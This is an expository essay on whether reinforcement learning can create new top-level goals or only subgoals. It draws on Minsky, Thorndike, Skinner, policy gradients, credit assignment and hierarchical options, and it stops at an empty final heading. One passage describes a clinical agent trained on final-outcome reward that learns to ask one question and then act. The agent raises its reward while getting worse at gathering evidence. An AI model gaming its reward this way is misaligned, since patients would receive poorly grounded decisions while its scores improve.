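# How learning from success and failure installs subgoals, and whether it can explain top-level goals

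## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Reinforcement is learning from results: a learner becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out well and less likely to repeat one that turns out badly. Psychologists have studied it in animals and people for over a century, and engineers now use it to train computer programs, a method called reinforcement learning. Reinforcement explains much of how a learner finds ways to get what it already wants, but it is much less clear whether it can explain how a learner comes to want something in the first place. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) and *The Emotion Machine* (2006) that it could not.

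Minsky's main example is a small child named Carol. It comes from *Attachments and Goals* (2005), a draft of the second part of *The Emotion Machine* that he posted on the MIT website. Carol has a fork, a spoon and a cup, and she wants to bake a pretend cake out of mud, the way she has seen her mother bake. She tries to fill the cup with the fork, but the mud slips through. Then she tries the spoon, and it works. The failure disappoints her and the success pleases her, so without being taught, she will probably use a spoon the next time she wants to fill a cup.

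Minsky has an imaginary student propose that Carol's brain links the goal "Fill Cup" to "Use Spoon" and puts a "don't" link between "Fill Cup" and "Use Fork". He accepts this as a start, though he thinks it leaves most of the process unexplained. Carol was also wearing a particular pair of shoes and may have frowned while she used the spoon, and something has to keep her from concluding that the shoes or the frown helped fill the cup. Working out which of many acts deserves credit for a result is called credit assignment. However her brain does this, Carol learns how to fill a cup, and the lesson doesn't change her existing goal of filling it.

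Now a stranger comes by and tells Carol that she is being naughty. Carol gets scared, stops what she is doing and runs to find her mother. Minsky doubts that she learns much about mud from this. She may remember the spot as dangerous and play somewhere safer next time. If such scares come often, she may become less adventurous in general.

When Carol reaches her mother, her mother scolds her for the mess she has made of her clothes and face, and Carol feels ashamed and begins to cry. Minsky thinks this teaches Carol a different kind of lesson, that filling cups with mud was not a good thing to want. If her mother had praised her instead, Carol would have felt proud and been more inclined to play that way again.

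Minsky had drawn the same distinctions nineteen years earlier, in "Attachment-Learning", section 17.2 of *The Society of Mind*. He wrote that after an ordinary success or failure, the learner changes the methods it uses to reach its goal. After a fright, it may change its description of the situation, so that it no longer pursues that goal in similar places. After praise or blame from someone it is attached to, it changes which goals it considers worth pursuing, as when a scolded child learns that "I ought not to want to achieve that goal at all!"

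These kinds of learning overlap more than the list suggests. A child who has become timid after a dozen frights has changed more than her description of one muddy corner. Minsky also had no direct evidence that the brain keeps separate machinery for each kind. In 1986 he presented the idea as a new theory, and the 2005 draft ends by calling these "only theories of mine". But the question that led him to the theory does not depend on it. The student's links explain how Carol connects goals she already has, but they don't answer Minsky's next question, "How do we get new goals that are not subgoals of existing ones?"

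Minsky illustrated this with laboratory animals in an undated interview with Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas. A hungry animal explores its cage, happens to press a lever and gets a bit of food. When it is hungry again, it tends to press levers. It has learned that finding and pressing a lever is a good subgoal for finding food. Minsky said that most behaviourists studied this sort of thing. Genes can build in hunger itself, so the puzzle is how people pick up goals during their lives that no gene specifies and that do not seem to serve any older goal.

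### Reward, value and goals

A reward is a signal that makes the behaviour before it more likely to happen again. Carol's satisfaction when the spoon works is an example. In a learning algorithm, the signal is a number, and a rule called the reward function sets how much reward each situation or action gets. A simple reward function for Carol would give 1 at the moment the cup becomes full and 0 at every other moment.

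A policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Carol's policy might at first be to grab the nearest tool, but after her experiment it is to take the spoon. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes the learner's task as choosing a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

Value is the total future reward that the learner can expect from a situation if it follows a given policy, usually with later reward counted for less. Written out, the value of a situation is the average of

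r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ the reward for the action after that, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards further off. Suppose that one spoonful fills Carol's cup and that γ is 0.9. With a loaded spoon over the cup, her next action earns the full reward, so the value of her situation is 1. With an empty spoon in her hand she must scoop first, and the value is 0.9. With empty hands she must also pick the spoon up, which gives 0.81. If she is holding the fork and her policy is to put it down and fetch the spoon, the value is about 0.73. If her policy is to go on digging with the fork, it is 0, because the cup never fills.

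Holding an empty spoon gives Carol no reward under this reward function, but it has a value of 0.9, which comes entirely from the full cup that will follow. This difference between reward and value lets us describe means and ends in reinforcement learning. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) note in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that people who build such models often treat highly rewarding situations as end goals and high-value situations as subgoals.

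Minsky defines a goal without mentioning reward. In *Common Sense*, the sixth part of the 2005 draft, his model is the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1957. The program compares a description of a possible future situation with the present one, picks the most serious difference and applies a technique that tends to reduce differences of that type. If the technique makes things worse, the program goes back and tries another. Minsky calls this kind of process a difference-engine, and says that to have a goal is to have a difference-engine working on it. For Carol, the description is of a cup full of mud and the difference is that the cup is now empty.

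The process needs almost nothing extra to produce subgoals because, as Minsky points out in the draft's section *Intentions and Goals*, every difference it has to remove becomes a further goal. Someone in Boston who must give a talk in New York tomorrow has to travel 200 miles and finish preparing the talk, and each of those jobs breaks up into smaller ones. A subgoal is a goal that the learner pursues because reaching it helps to reach another goal. A top-level goal is one that the learner holds for its own sake, not as a means to another of its goals.

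One rough way to tell a subgoal from a top-level goal is to see whether the person still pursues it when it no longer serves another goal. If someone hands Carol a cup already full of mud and she loses interest in the spoon, using the spoon was a subgoal. If she keeps hold of it for a minute or two, that may only be habit. The same test applies to the goals above it. Filling the cup serves the make-believe cake, and the cake may serve a wish to be like her mother, or it may serve nothing further. Minsky suggests that her interest in the mud could have begun as a casual urge to play with whatever lay near. There is a fact about where Carol's chain of goals ends, even if neither she nor anyone watching her knows it.

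Suppose that when her mother scolded her, Carol already wanted her mother's approval for its own sake. Then the scolding could have taught her only that playing with mud puts that approval at risk. Leaving mud alone would be a new method serving an old goal, as the spoon was, and her top-level goals would not have changed. On Minsky's account, the wish to play with mud itself comes to matter less to her, because praise or blame from someone like her mother, whom he calls an "imprimer", acts directly on a child's goals. Carol's behaviour over the next few days would look much the same on either account.

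People also tend to confuse the reward function with the top-level goal. The reward hypothesis encourages this, because it holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximisation of expected total reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) separates the case where the goals are the agent's own desires from the case where they belong to the agent's designer. When an engineer writes a reward function, it expresses what the engineer wants, but the trained learner may end up pursuing something different. In Carol's case, nobody wrote a reward function, and the rule that gives a reward of 1 for a full cup is an outsider's guess at what motivates her.

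Some philosophers tie desire to reward much more closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) describes Timothy Schroeder's theory, which builds on work by Fred Dretske. On this theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. In this sense, Carol wants a full cup if the thought or sight of one reinforces the methods that led to it. A new top-level goal would then be a new source of reward in the learner. This is a minority view. The same entry reports that most philosophers who write on desire identify it with a disposition to act. Such a disposition can change without any change in what the learner finds rewarding.

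### A weak and a strong reading

Minsky's claim has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that standard reinforcement learning theory takes its criterion of success as given. The theory explains how a learner gets better at earning reward, but not why one thing rather than another is rewarding.

Reinforcement learning researchers acknowledge that their methods take the reward function as given. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, write that the field's theory and algorithms are "completely insensitive to the source of rewards", apart from a requirement that rewards stay within some bound. They consider this a strength, because one framework can cover hunger, addictive drugs and electrical stimulation of the brain, but also a weakness, because it defers the question of where reward functions come from. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards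 Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, describe typical research as helping an agent to achieve its goals "however they came to be defined". In a chess example from Amir and colleagues, the designer decides beforehand that a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and playing does not change those values. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, write that engineers supply a machine's reward function, while biologists trace an animal's back to evolution. Some theories explain more by deriving reward from the body's need to keep temperature, water and the like within safe limits, but they still leave it to evolution to explain those limits.

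So the weak reading is right and hardly controversial, but it is also fairly modest. Even if a theory starts from a given reward function, real learners might still acquire new goals by trial and error.

On the strong reading, no history of success and failure, however long or varied, could produce a new top-level goal. Minsky comes close to this view. In the 2005 draft he announces an argument that we cannot get our high-level values by "learning from experience" in the way we learn other things, and in the Edge interview he says that ordinary positive reinforcement "can only reinforce sub-goals", whereas values need "some external source of selection". The reasoning is that an outcome can count as a success only if there is already a goal for it to meet.

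Taken literally, though, the strong reading would contradict Minsky's own theory. In the 1986 text, he classes a parent's scolding among "failure or reward signals" and says that these do change the child's goals. He must mean success and failure at goals the learner already holds, as in the fork-and-spoon example. With that restriction, the strong reading rules out trial and error as a source of top-level goals but leaves room for the two sources Minsky accepts, instinct and the people to whom a child becomes attached.

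Evidence can affect the two readings differently. Suppose that Carol, after a summer of making mud cakes, starts spooning sand from one heap to another with no cup around, and keeps doing it for years. This would count against the strong reading, provided that the spooning was more than habit and did not serve some other goal, such as an inborn pleasure in practising a skill. The weak reading would be unaffected, because the theory would still not explain why full cups pleased her in the first place. Showing that every reinforcement learning algorithm ever written needs a reward function from outside would do little to support the strong reading, because a learner trained under a fixed reward function may still end up pursuing something that is not in the function.

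Singh and colleagues take an animal's basic rewards to be ones that evolution built in because they mattered for reproduction, and natural selection looks much like a history of success and failure over generations. If it counts as one, hunger is a counterexample to the strong reading. Minsky treats hunger as built in and doesn't see it as a problem for his claim, so the claim has to be about what a single learner can acquire within its own lifetime.

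## How reward strengthens methods under a fixed goal

Reinforcement is easiest to study when the learner wants the same thing throughout and only its methods change. In *Animal Intelligence*, the psychologist Edward Thorndike (1911) described experiments that nearly meet this condition, most of which he had run in 1897 and 1898. He shut a hungry cat in a small barred box, left food outside in plain sight, and timed how long the cat took to escape. In the box he called A, a string ran from a hanging wire loop to the bolt on the door. If the cat clawed or bit the loop, or rubbed against it in a certain way, the bolt came free and a weight pulled the door open.

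Thorndike tried to keep the motive constant. He wanted each cat to be as hungry on its twentieth trial as on its first, so he gave young cats only a quarter of a cubic centimetre of fish or meat each time they got out.

A cat new to the boxes would squeeze at the openings, bite the bars and claw at everything in reach until it caught the loop by accident. *Animal Intelligence* lists cat 12's escape times over 24 trials in box A. The first six were 160, 30, 90, 60, 15 and 28 seconds, and the last six were 5, 10, 8, 6, 6 and 7. The times drop steeply and then level off, with some rises near the start. Thorndike attributed early rises like these to luck, since a cat that has escaped only once or twice may still be hitting the loop by chance.

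Thorndike thought that the pleasure of success gradually stamped in the movement that had worked, while the others died out. The movement did not need any sensible connection with the result. In another box, Z, he let cats out whenever they licked themselves. They soon learned to lick themselves when he put them in, although over time the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head and one or two motions of the tongue.

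Thorndike called his general rule the law of effect. Other things being equal, an animal's responses to a situation become more firmly connected with it when they are accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction, and are then more likely to recur in that situation. Discomfort weakens the connection, and the greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve, such as food when hungry or company when lonely. The law needs a separate definition like this because it would be true by definition if "satisfying" just meant "whatever strengthens a response". He thought that only observation could show for certain what satisfies a given animal. This was not obvious even in his own boxes, where the young cats paid little attention to the food and seemed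 to struggle mainly to get out.

B. F. Skinner, the Harvard psychologist who extended this work from the 1930s on, dropped talk of satisfaction and measured how often an animal performed an action. He used the word "operant" for a class of actions that have the same effect on the world, such as all the ways a pigeon can raise its head above a certain line. If a food tray opens each time the head crosses the line, a hungry pigeon raises its head more and more often. The training has given it a method for getting food, which it doesn't use when it is well fed and food is not a goal.

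### Minsky's reinforcement operator

Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), put this kind of learning into arithmetic. He described a machine that produces varied behaviour and a "Trainer" that sends it a signal after a success or a failure. The Trainer doesn't have to know how to solve the problem. It only has to recognise success, or at least improvement. Suppose that the machine makes a certain choice with probability p. After a reward, the new probability p′ is

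p′ = qp + (1 − q)

where q is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The rule moves the probability a fraction 1 − q of the way towards certainty.

Let p be the probability that Carol will use the spoon to fill her cup, starting at 0.5, and let q be 0.8. After one success, p is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. After a second it is 0.68, and after a third 0.744. Each success closes a fifth of the remaining gap between p and 1, so p rises by less each time and never reaches 1. Ten successes in a row would bring it to about 0.95.

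After a failure, Minsky moves the probability the same fraction of the way towards zero:

p′ = qp

If the spoon bends on Carol's fourth try and the mud falls off, p drops from 0.744 to about 0.595. The same rule applies to the fork. If she had started with the fork and failed, its probability would have dropped from 0.5 to 0.4, and the spoon's would have risen to 0.6.

With q at 0.2, one success would raise the spoon from 0.5 to 0.9, and one failure would then lower it to 0.18. Carol would adapt quickly if the mud changed, but a single bad scoop could mislead her. With q close to 1, she would learn slowly but average out her luck over many tries. Minsky showed that the rule computes a running average of past results in which older ones count for less and less.

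Neither formula has a term for the cup or for Carol's wish to fill it. If a different Trainer rewarded her for using the fork, the same arithmetic would instead strengthen her tendency to use the fork.

### The policy gradient

Minsky doubted that such gradual, statistical learning should play a central part in models of intelligence. It has since become central to the training of AI systems, in a form that can handle far more situations. His operator needs a stored probability for every choice in every situation, which is hopeless for a program that plays chess or writes text. A neural network computes the probabilities from a set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. Changing one parameter can shift the network's behaviour in many situations at once. A common rule for changing them is the policy gradient:

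Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters, s is the situation, a is the action the learner took in it, and π(a | s) is the probability its policy gave that action. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), has one entry for each parameter, which measures how strongly a small increase in that parameter would raise the logarithm of the action's probability. The gradient therefore determines which parameters change and in what proportions.

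A is the advantage, the reward the learner got minus the reward it could have expected. *DRACO* (2026), a paper on training language models for long tasks, explains that a positive advantage makes the action more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves its probability unchanged. The learning rate α is a small number that scales every step, much as 1 − q does in Minsky's formula.

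*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) begins with the goal of raising average reward, and the rule follows from that goal. For a single choice, the average reward is the sum over all actions of π(a) r(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a and r(a) is its reward. Changing the parameters changes only the probabilities, so the gradient of the average is the sum of r(a) ∇π(a). Since ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇ log π(a), that sum is the average of r(a) ∇ log π(a) over the actions the learner takes. The learner can therefore estimate the gradient from its own trials, without knowing why any action works. Subtracting the expected reward from r(a) leaves the average the same and makes the estimates less noisy.

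A policy with a single parameter illustrates the rule. Suppose Carol picks the spoon with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and otherwise picks the fork. When θ is 0, p is 0.5. The spoon earns a reward of 1 and the fork earns 0, so her expected reward is 0.5. If she uses the spoon, the advantage is 0.5 and the gradient of log p is 1 − p, also 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, θ rises by their product, 0.25, and p rises to about 0.56. If she uses the fork, the advantage is −0.5 and the gradient is −0.5, because raising θ makes the fork less likely. The product is again 0.25, so she becomes more likely to use the spoon whichever tool she tries.

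Language model training often estimates the expected reward from a group of attempts at the same task, as in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In the version that *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses, the advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group's average. If one attempt in four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has −0.25.

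Like Minsky's operator, all these versions change the policy and leave the reward function as it was.

### Where new behaviour comes from

If all four attempts fail, each earns exactly the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the batch. Minsky's operator does respond to failure, by making the failed choice less likely, but it cannot add a choice that the machine doesn't already produce. In his words, it "merely selects that which the Trainer likes from that which has occurred".

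In *Learning and Memory*, section 7.5 of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky objected to the idea that people learn only through reward. A learner has to do something before anyone can reward it, so using reward to explain how people learn to solve hard problems leads to a "deadly circularity". Minsky thought this caused little trouble for Ivan Pavlov, whose animals only had to connect new signals, such as a sound, with responses they already had. Skinner did study new behaviour, and showed that it became more frequent when reward followed it. But in Minsky's view, this work never explained how a brain first produces the new behaviour.

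The usual reply is that variation supplies the candidates. Thorndike's cats instinctively clawed and bit at many things, and success strengthened one of these movements. Minsky's own 1961 design includes a device that generates varied behaviour, and a program can explore by sometimes choosing at random. Evolution works similarly, with mutation supplying variants and survival sorting them. Skinner's *Selection by consequences* treats natural selection and reinforcement as two cases of one kind of causation.

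Reward can also change what the learner will try next. Thorndike noticed that a cat that had clawed its way out of one box clawed more and squeezed less in the next. Skinner used this in a procedure called shaping. To get a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall, he first gave it food for turning slightly towards the spot, then only for moving towards it, and finally only for touching it with its beak. A hungry bird that was used to the food tray usually learned this in two or three minutes, whereas waiting for the first peck to happen by itself could have taken days. So Minsky's point holds for any single reward, but a series of rewards can produce behaviour that the learner would rarely have shown without them.

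Shaping depends on a trainer who can recognise the partial steps. When only complete success earns a reward, random variation quickly becomes hopeless. If a task takes ten choices in a row, each with ten options and only one of them right, a random attempt has a one in ten billion chance of success. Real problems can be far harder. Minsky cited an estimate by the mathematician Claude Shannon that following every line of play in chess would involve about 10^120 moves.

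Partial credit helps only if the learner's attempts earn some. Minsky called this difficulty the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills of the American Southwest. In many hard problems, a small change in the method makes either no difference or a very large one, so a learner that improves by small steps gets little guidance about which changes to make. He thought a learner facing very hard problems needed a well-graded series of easier ones, considerable abilities to begin with, or, failing those, exploration on the scale of evolution. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing already has such abilities, so its first attempts are much better than random strings of words.

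The circularity objection is about actions and is separate from Minsky's claim about goals. Even a machine that could generate every possible way to fill a cup would still need a reason to prefer a full cup to an empty one.

### Which decision earned the reward

Even after a success, a learner still faces the problem of credit assignment, as Carol did with her shoes and her frown. Thorndike expected a cat to learn quickly if a door opened one second after the cat turned a button, but almost never to learn if the door opened 500 seconds later. He also thought that a cat would learn less from turning the button with its nose if it was busy clawing at an opening at the time. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces current research on the problem back to Minsky's 1961 paper.

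Minsky had faced the problem ten years before that paper. In the summer of 1951, he and Dean Edmonds, a fellow graduate student at Princeton, built SNARC, a learning machine with 40 artificial neurons. According to a 2019 article in The Scientist, each neuron had a knob that set its probability of passing on a signal and a capacitor that kept a trace of its firing for a few seconds. When the machine received a reward, a chain turned the knobs of the neurons that had fired recently, making them more likely to fire again.

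SNARC learned to get through simple mazes but not harder ones. Minsky explained why in *Reinforcement and Reward*, another section of *The Society of Mind*. A machine of limited size has to use the same parts for different purposes. In a complicated maze, a unit might suggest a good direction and soon afterwards a bad one. If the run ended well, the reward strengthened both suggestions, and over time the good and bad effects tended to cancel out.

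Changing how far back the reward reaches doesn't solve this. If the reward strengthens only the last few moves before success, the machine can learn only short solutions. If it reaches further back, it strengthens more of the machine's mistakes along the way and may overwrite things the machine learned earlier.

Repetition can sort out some of the confusion. If Carol frowns as often with the fork as with the spoon, frowning comes before failure as often as before success, and over many trials the pushes towards and away from frowning roughly cancel. But the number of trials needed grows with the number of decisions. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits the signal that reaches each decision into that decision's own contribution and the contributions of all the others, which act as noise. If 100 decisions contribute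 independently and equally to a score, 99 per cent of the variation in the score comes from decisions other than the one being adjusted. SNARC had the added problem that one knob had to serve several places in the maze, so no amount of repetition could give each place its own setting.

R. M. Friedberg encountered a more extreme version in the late 1950s with a program meant to learn to write programs. It generated random programs of 64 instructions for a very simple simulated computer, ran them and checked the results. One task was to compute the AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, and store the answer in a particular place. After a success, the learning program raised the chance that each instruction would appear again in the same position.

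The program solved some extremely simple problems, but Minsky reported that it took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance, which here means drawing 64 new instructions at random for every attempt. An instruction that copies a bit is useful only if another instruction later uses the copy, so by itself it has hardly any merit to reward. The program also changed only one instruction at a time, so each new attempt was close to one that had already failed.

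Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, tried to improve the design. With several changes and some useful instructions supplied at the start, the machine improved until it did only slightly worse than chance. Versions that scored their instructions generally beat versions that didn't, and they took this as a sign that scoring could be the basis of a learning machine. Minsky thought the changes had helped only by making the search more random, and he wanted to see the machine beat chance before accepting their conclusion. The comparison does suggest that scoring was of some use to this machine, but a learning method that does worse than chance has little value. Minsky concluded that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together. He agreed with Allen Newell that researchers should work on breaking problems into subgoals.

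### How present methods share out credit

Basic GRPO has much the same problem as SNARC, because it gives the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model writes in an attempt. *TACO* (2026) describes the consequences for models that use software tools. Training strengthens a useless tool call whenever the final answer is right, and weakens a useful one whenever a later call spoils the answer.

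Researchers have proposed many ways to divide the credit more finely. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts 56 core methods, some of which assign credit to single tokens and others to reasoning steps or whole turns. One older approach compares what happened with a learned estimate of the value of each situation. Another gives rewards before the task ends. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes a method that credits an early turn partly for the quality of its own search and partly for the final result.

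*VETTA* (2026) gives an example in which a model in a simulated household has to look at a book under a desk lamp. The model goes to a desk, picks up the book and turns on the lamp, and these three turns receive credits of 1.494, 2.348 and 1.875. The method then adjusts the credit within each turn. In the command for picking up the book, "take" gains 0.180 and "from" loses 0.695. This leaves "from" with about 1.65, so the training still reinforces it, but less than the words around it.

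These methods reduce the noise, but each needs a further source of judgement. Someone has to decide what a good search is before it can be rewarded, and a learned estimate can be wrong. Pignatelli and colleagues add that researchers still lack an agreed mathematical definition of credit.

Rewarding only the final result has its own risks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), a model can ask for medical information before it chooses what to do. In one version of the training, the only reward is the usefulness of the final action minus a penalty for each question. This reward doesn't show which question changed the decision, or whether the model chose well despite having too little evidence. The model may therefore learn to ask one question and then choose an action. This can work well enough on common cases to raise its average reward, even though the model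 has become worse at gathering evidence.

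## How dividing a problem into subgoals makes it learnable

Allen Newell, who co-wrote the General Problem Solver, doubted that a chess program could learn much from the results of its games alone. A win, loss or draw carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, and the program makes a vast number of decisions before reaching it. In a passage that Minsky quotes in his 1961 paper, Newell argues that each game has to yield much more information, and that the way to get it is to break the problem into parts. "The unit of success is the goal," he writes. The program reinforces a goal's subgoals if it achieves the goal and inhibits them if it fails.

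Suppose the program's goal is to win a rook, and its subgoals are to pin the rook against the king and then attack it with a pawn. If it wins the rook, it has learned something about winning rooks, even if it later loses the game. A game with twenty such goals gives it twenty results to learn from instead of one.

Newell added that the program actually reinforces the rule that proposed the subgoal. This makes the lesson more useful, because the program may never again encounter that rook on that square, but a rule such as "if a rook stands in line with the king, try to pin it" applies to many positions.

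Minsky thought that many people working on neural networks did not see how urgent the problem of dividing credit among decisions was. If a game takes a million decisions, a machine could give each one a millionth of the credit. But that works only if the decisions contribute almost independently, and Minsky thought that machines of this kind could solve only weak problems. He also noticed that Friedberg and his colleagues, whose program-writing machine had done worse than chance, eventually had some real success by splitting the task into parts and solving one part after another. They used no reinforcement in those trials. So subgoals can help by making the search smaller, even when no credit is being shared out.

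### How much smaller the search becomes

Minsky's example is a problem with 10 choices at each step and a solution 20 steps long, which gives 10^20 possible paths. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years to try them all.

Now suppose the learner knows four situations that the solution passes through, at steps 4, 8, 12 and 16. It can search for a way to the first, then for a way from there to the second, and so on. Each of the five searches covers four steps and has 10^4 paths, so there are 50,000 paths in total. The same computer would finish in 0.05 milliseconds. The total is so much smaller because dividing the problem means adding the path counts of the five searches instead of multiplying them.

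The subgoals have to be well placed. If all four came in the first four steps, the learner would still have to search 10^16 paths through the remaining 16 steps.

The learner also has to know what the subgoals are. Suppose it has 100 candidates for each of the four and doesn't know which are right. There are then 10^8 possible plans, and testing each one takes up to 50,000 paths. In the worst case the learner tries 5 × 10^12 paths, which would take the computer about 83 minutes. That is 100 million times as many paths as when it knew the subgoals, but still only one 20-millionth as many as in a blind search. The learner can do better if it remembers the stretches it has already searched, because many plans share them. Counting those from the start and to the goal, there are only 30,200 different stretches, and searching them all takes about 3 × 10^8 paths.

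Minsky made a similar calculation. He estimated that even if a planner failed a million times before finding a good set of subgoals, planning would still reduce the total number of trials by a factor of perhaps 10^10. (The exact figure is nearer 2 × 10^9.) He concluded that practically any ability to plan is worth having on a hard problem.

This is true only if the learner can keep its list of candidate subgoals fairly short. Four steps may already lead to 10,000 situations. A learner that considered 10,000 candidates for each subgoal, and remembered nothing from one plan to the next, could end up trying 5 × 10^20 paths, which is more than it would try without subgoals. It would break even at just under 6,700 candidates for each subgoal. Most of the saving therefore comes from knowledge that lets the learner rule out bad subgoals.

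Good subgoals also let random attempts succeed often enough to be reinforced. A random attempt at one four-step stretch succeeds about once in 10,000 tries, compared with once in 10^20 for the whole problem. If the learner also gets a reward at each subgoal, it can learn the stretches one at a time.

### Getting subgoals from differences

The General Problem Solver got its subgoals from the differences between its current situation and its goal. *Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982) describes the program's rules as pairing each kind of difference with a method to try. Newell and his colleagues called this means-ends analysis.

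Minsky applies the idea to a hungry person who has only a can of soup, an example expanded slightly here. The goal is to have eaten the soup, and the most serious difference is that the soup is still sealed in the can. The person knows that a can opener opens sealed cans. But the opener is in a drawer, which is a new difference, so fetching it becomes a subgoal of opening the can. Once the can is open, the person compares the situation with the goal again. There is nothing to eat the soup from, so finding a bowl becomes the next subgoal, and then finding a spoon. The person never has to think of the whole sequence in advance, because each subgoal comes from a difference that is still there.

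The program worked on problems such as short proofs in logic. In one proof, it had to turn "S and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and S". It first detected that S was on the wrong side of the "and". Its table listed swapping the two sides as a method for differences of position, and this gave "(not-P implies Q) and S". It compared this with the goal and found an "implies" where the goal had an "or". Another method from the table changed the expression to "(P or Q) and S". The last difference was the order of P and Q, and another swap completed the proof.

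According to *Difference-Engines*, section 7.8 of *The Society of Mind*, a difference-engine must contain a description of the situation it should bring about and methods for reducing particular differences between the current situation and that one. It then produces its own subgoals, but the description and the methods have to come from somewhere else. In the General Problem Solver, the programmers supplied both, although Newell, Shaw and Simon suggested that the program might itself work on finding useful kinds of difference.

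Learning from success and failure could fill in the rest of the table. When Carol gets mud into her cup with the spoon, she can store "spoon" as a method for the difference "the cup is empty". Newell wanted to reinforce this kind of rule.

Means-ends analysis has a serious weakness, though. In *Common Sense*, Minsky's student asks what happens if Carol places a block that removes one difference but stops her from building the rest of her arch. Minsky admits that Newell and Simon's program could not plan several steps ahead, so it could not accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. He thinks this is why they moved on to other things, and he regrets that they did.

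### Who should get the reward when the plan fails

Newell's proposal raises the awkward question of what to do when a subgoal succeeds but the larger goal fails. Minsky discusses this in *Local Responsibility*, section 7.7 of *The Society of Mind*. Alice owns a wholesale store and asks Bill, her manager, to increase sales. Bill tells Charles, the salesman, to sell more radios. Charles gets a large order on good terms, but radios are in short supply and the firm can't deliver them. Alice has good reason to punish Bill, who should have checked the stock, but it is less clear whether anyone should reward Charles.

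Under what Minsky calls local reward, Bill rewards Charles for doing what Bill asked. Under global reward, Charles gets nothing, because his order did not help Alice.

Suppose Charles wins the order on 90 per cent of his visits, but the firm has enough radios for only one order in five. With local reward, he is rewarded after 90 per cent of his visits and learns a good deal about how to sell. With global reward, he is rewarded after only 18 per cent, so most of his good sales pitches go unrewarded and he learns much more slowly.

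But suppose that Charles could also look at the stock before each visit and offer only what the firm has. Under local reward he would gain nothing by doing this, so he would have no reason to learn it and would go on getting better at winning orders that the firm can't fill. Under global reward it would raise his share of rewarded visits from 18 to 90 per cent. Minsky likewise thinks that global reward can produce more responsible behaviour, and that it suits a learner that has plenty of time or for which mistakes are very dangerous. Local reward lets many parts of a mind learn different things at once. It is also easier to build, because each reward depends only on one agent and its supervisor, while global reward requires machinery that can trace an unbroken chain of achieved subgoals up to the original goal.

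Newell's rule would strengthen whatever Charles did to win the order, because the goal of selling radios succeeded. It would weaken whatever led Bill to pick radios, because the goal of increasing sales failed. This seems about right, but the rule still doesn't teach Charles to check the stock.

Minsky adds that a reward for an action has to be tied to the subgoal the action served. A child building a tower may need to push one block aside to make room for another. She should learn that pushing is useful for making room. If she instead learns to push blocks whenever she builds a tower, she will have trouble finishing one.

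### Options

Reinforcement learning researchers now usually call this kind of reusable part an option, an idea that Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh set out in 1999. *Hierarchically organized behavior and its neural foundations* (Botvinick, Niv and Barto, 2009) explains how options work and what we might learn from them about brains. An option consists of the situations in which the learner can start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for stopping. Carol might be able to start her option for filling a cup whenever she has a spoon, a cup and some mud. Its policy is to scoop, carry and tip, and it stops when the cup is full. Options can contain other options, so an option for making a mud cake could include the one for filling a cup.

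An option lets the learner treat a long series of actions as one choice. Botvinick and colleagues give the example of a goal that takes seven correct actions in a row. If the learner already has one option that covers the first four and another that covers the last three, it needs to make only two correct choices. If there are ten basic actions, a learner choosing among them at random has a 1 in 10 million chance of getting all seven right. With the two options added, it has 12 choices at each step and a 1 in 144 chance of picking the right two in a row. Credit assignment also gets easier, because the learner has two decisions to adjust instead of seven.

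They tested this in a simulated building with four rooms. At each moment the agent could step to one of the eight squares around it, or choose an option that took it to one of the two doors of the room it was in. They trained the door options first and then put a reward at a goal square. The agent learned the way to the goal faster with the options than with single steps alone. This comparison slightly favors the options, since they had already had some training. When the agent had to learn the options and the route together, it was slower at first than the agent without options, but it still settled on the best route sooner.

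Options that led to squares beside the windows, which were no use for reaching the goal, made the agent learn more slowly than it would have with no options, because it wasted time on them.

Good options could also keep the agent from finding a shorter route. Botvinick and colleagues opened a shortcut between two of the rooms and trained the agent again. With single steps only, it used the shortcut in 79 per cent of its last trips, and its average trip took 9.73 steps. With the door options, it never used the shortcut in those trips, and the average was 11.79 steps, about a fifth longer. The agent had found an adequate route through the doors and stopped exploring. Similarly, Abraham Luchins reported in 1942 that people who had practised one way of solving a set of word problems were worse at problems that needed a different way.

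### How a program can find subgoals

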